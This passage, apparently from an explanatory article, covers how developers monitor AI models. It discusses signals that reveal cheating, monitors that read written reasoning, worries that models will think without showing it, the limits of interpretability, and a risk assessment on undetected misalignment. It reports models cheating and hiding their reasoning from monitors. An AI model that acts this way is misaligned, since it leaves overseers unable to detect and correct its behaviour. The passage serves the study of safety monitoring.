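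Goodfire and OpenAI give more immediate reasons for optimism. If cheating has a clear internal signal, a monitor could detect it even when the model doesn't write it down. If OpenAI is right about July, a monitor that reads written reasoning would have been enough to warn of one of the most serious incidents so far.

Lindsey is less confident that reading what models write will keep working. He and others at Anthropic worry that models will do more of their thinking without showing it in their reasoning. Greater ability can cause this as well as penalties, so it could happen even if a developer never penalises reasoning. Monitors of internal activity are meant to detect the thinking that the reasoning leaves out. Anthropic already uses some monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

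Researchers have also had to lower their ambitions for understanding how models work internally. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team has now made a similar change, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. A monitor can be useful without such an account, but nobody can then show that it would detect a kind of misbehaviour it has not encountered before.

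In its August 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic judges that its safeguards are "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. It judges them only "somewhat likely" to do so for severe, undetected misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic therefore also relies on a separate argument that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist, based on its experience with earlier models and on how it trains and tests current ones.
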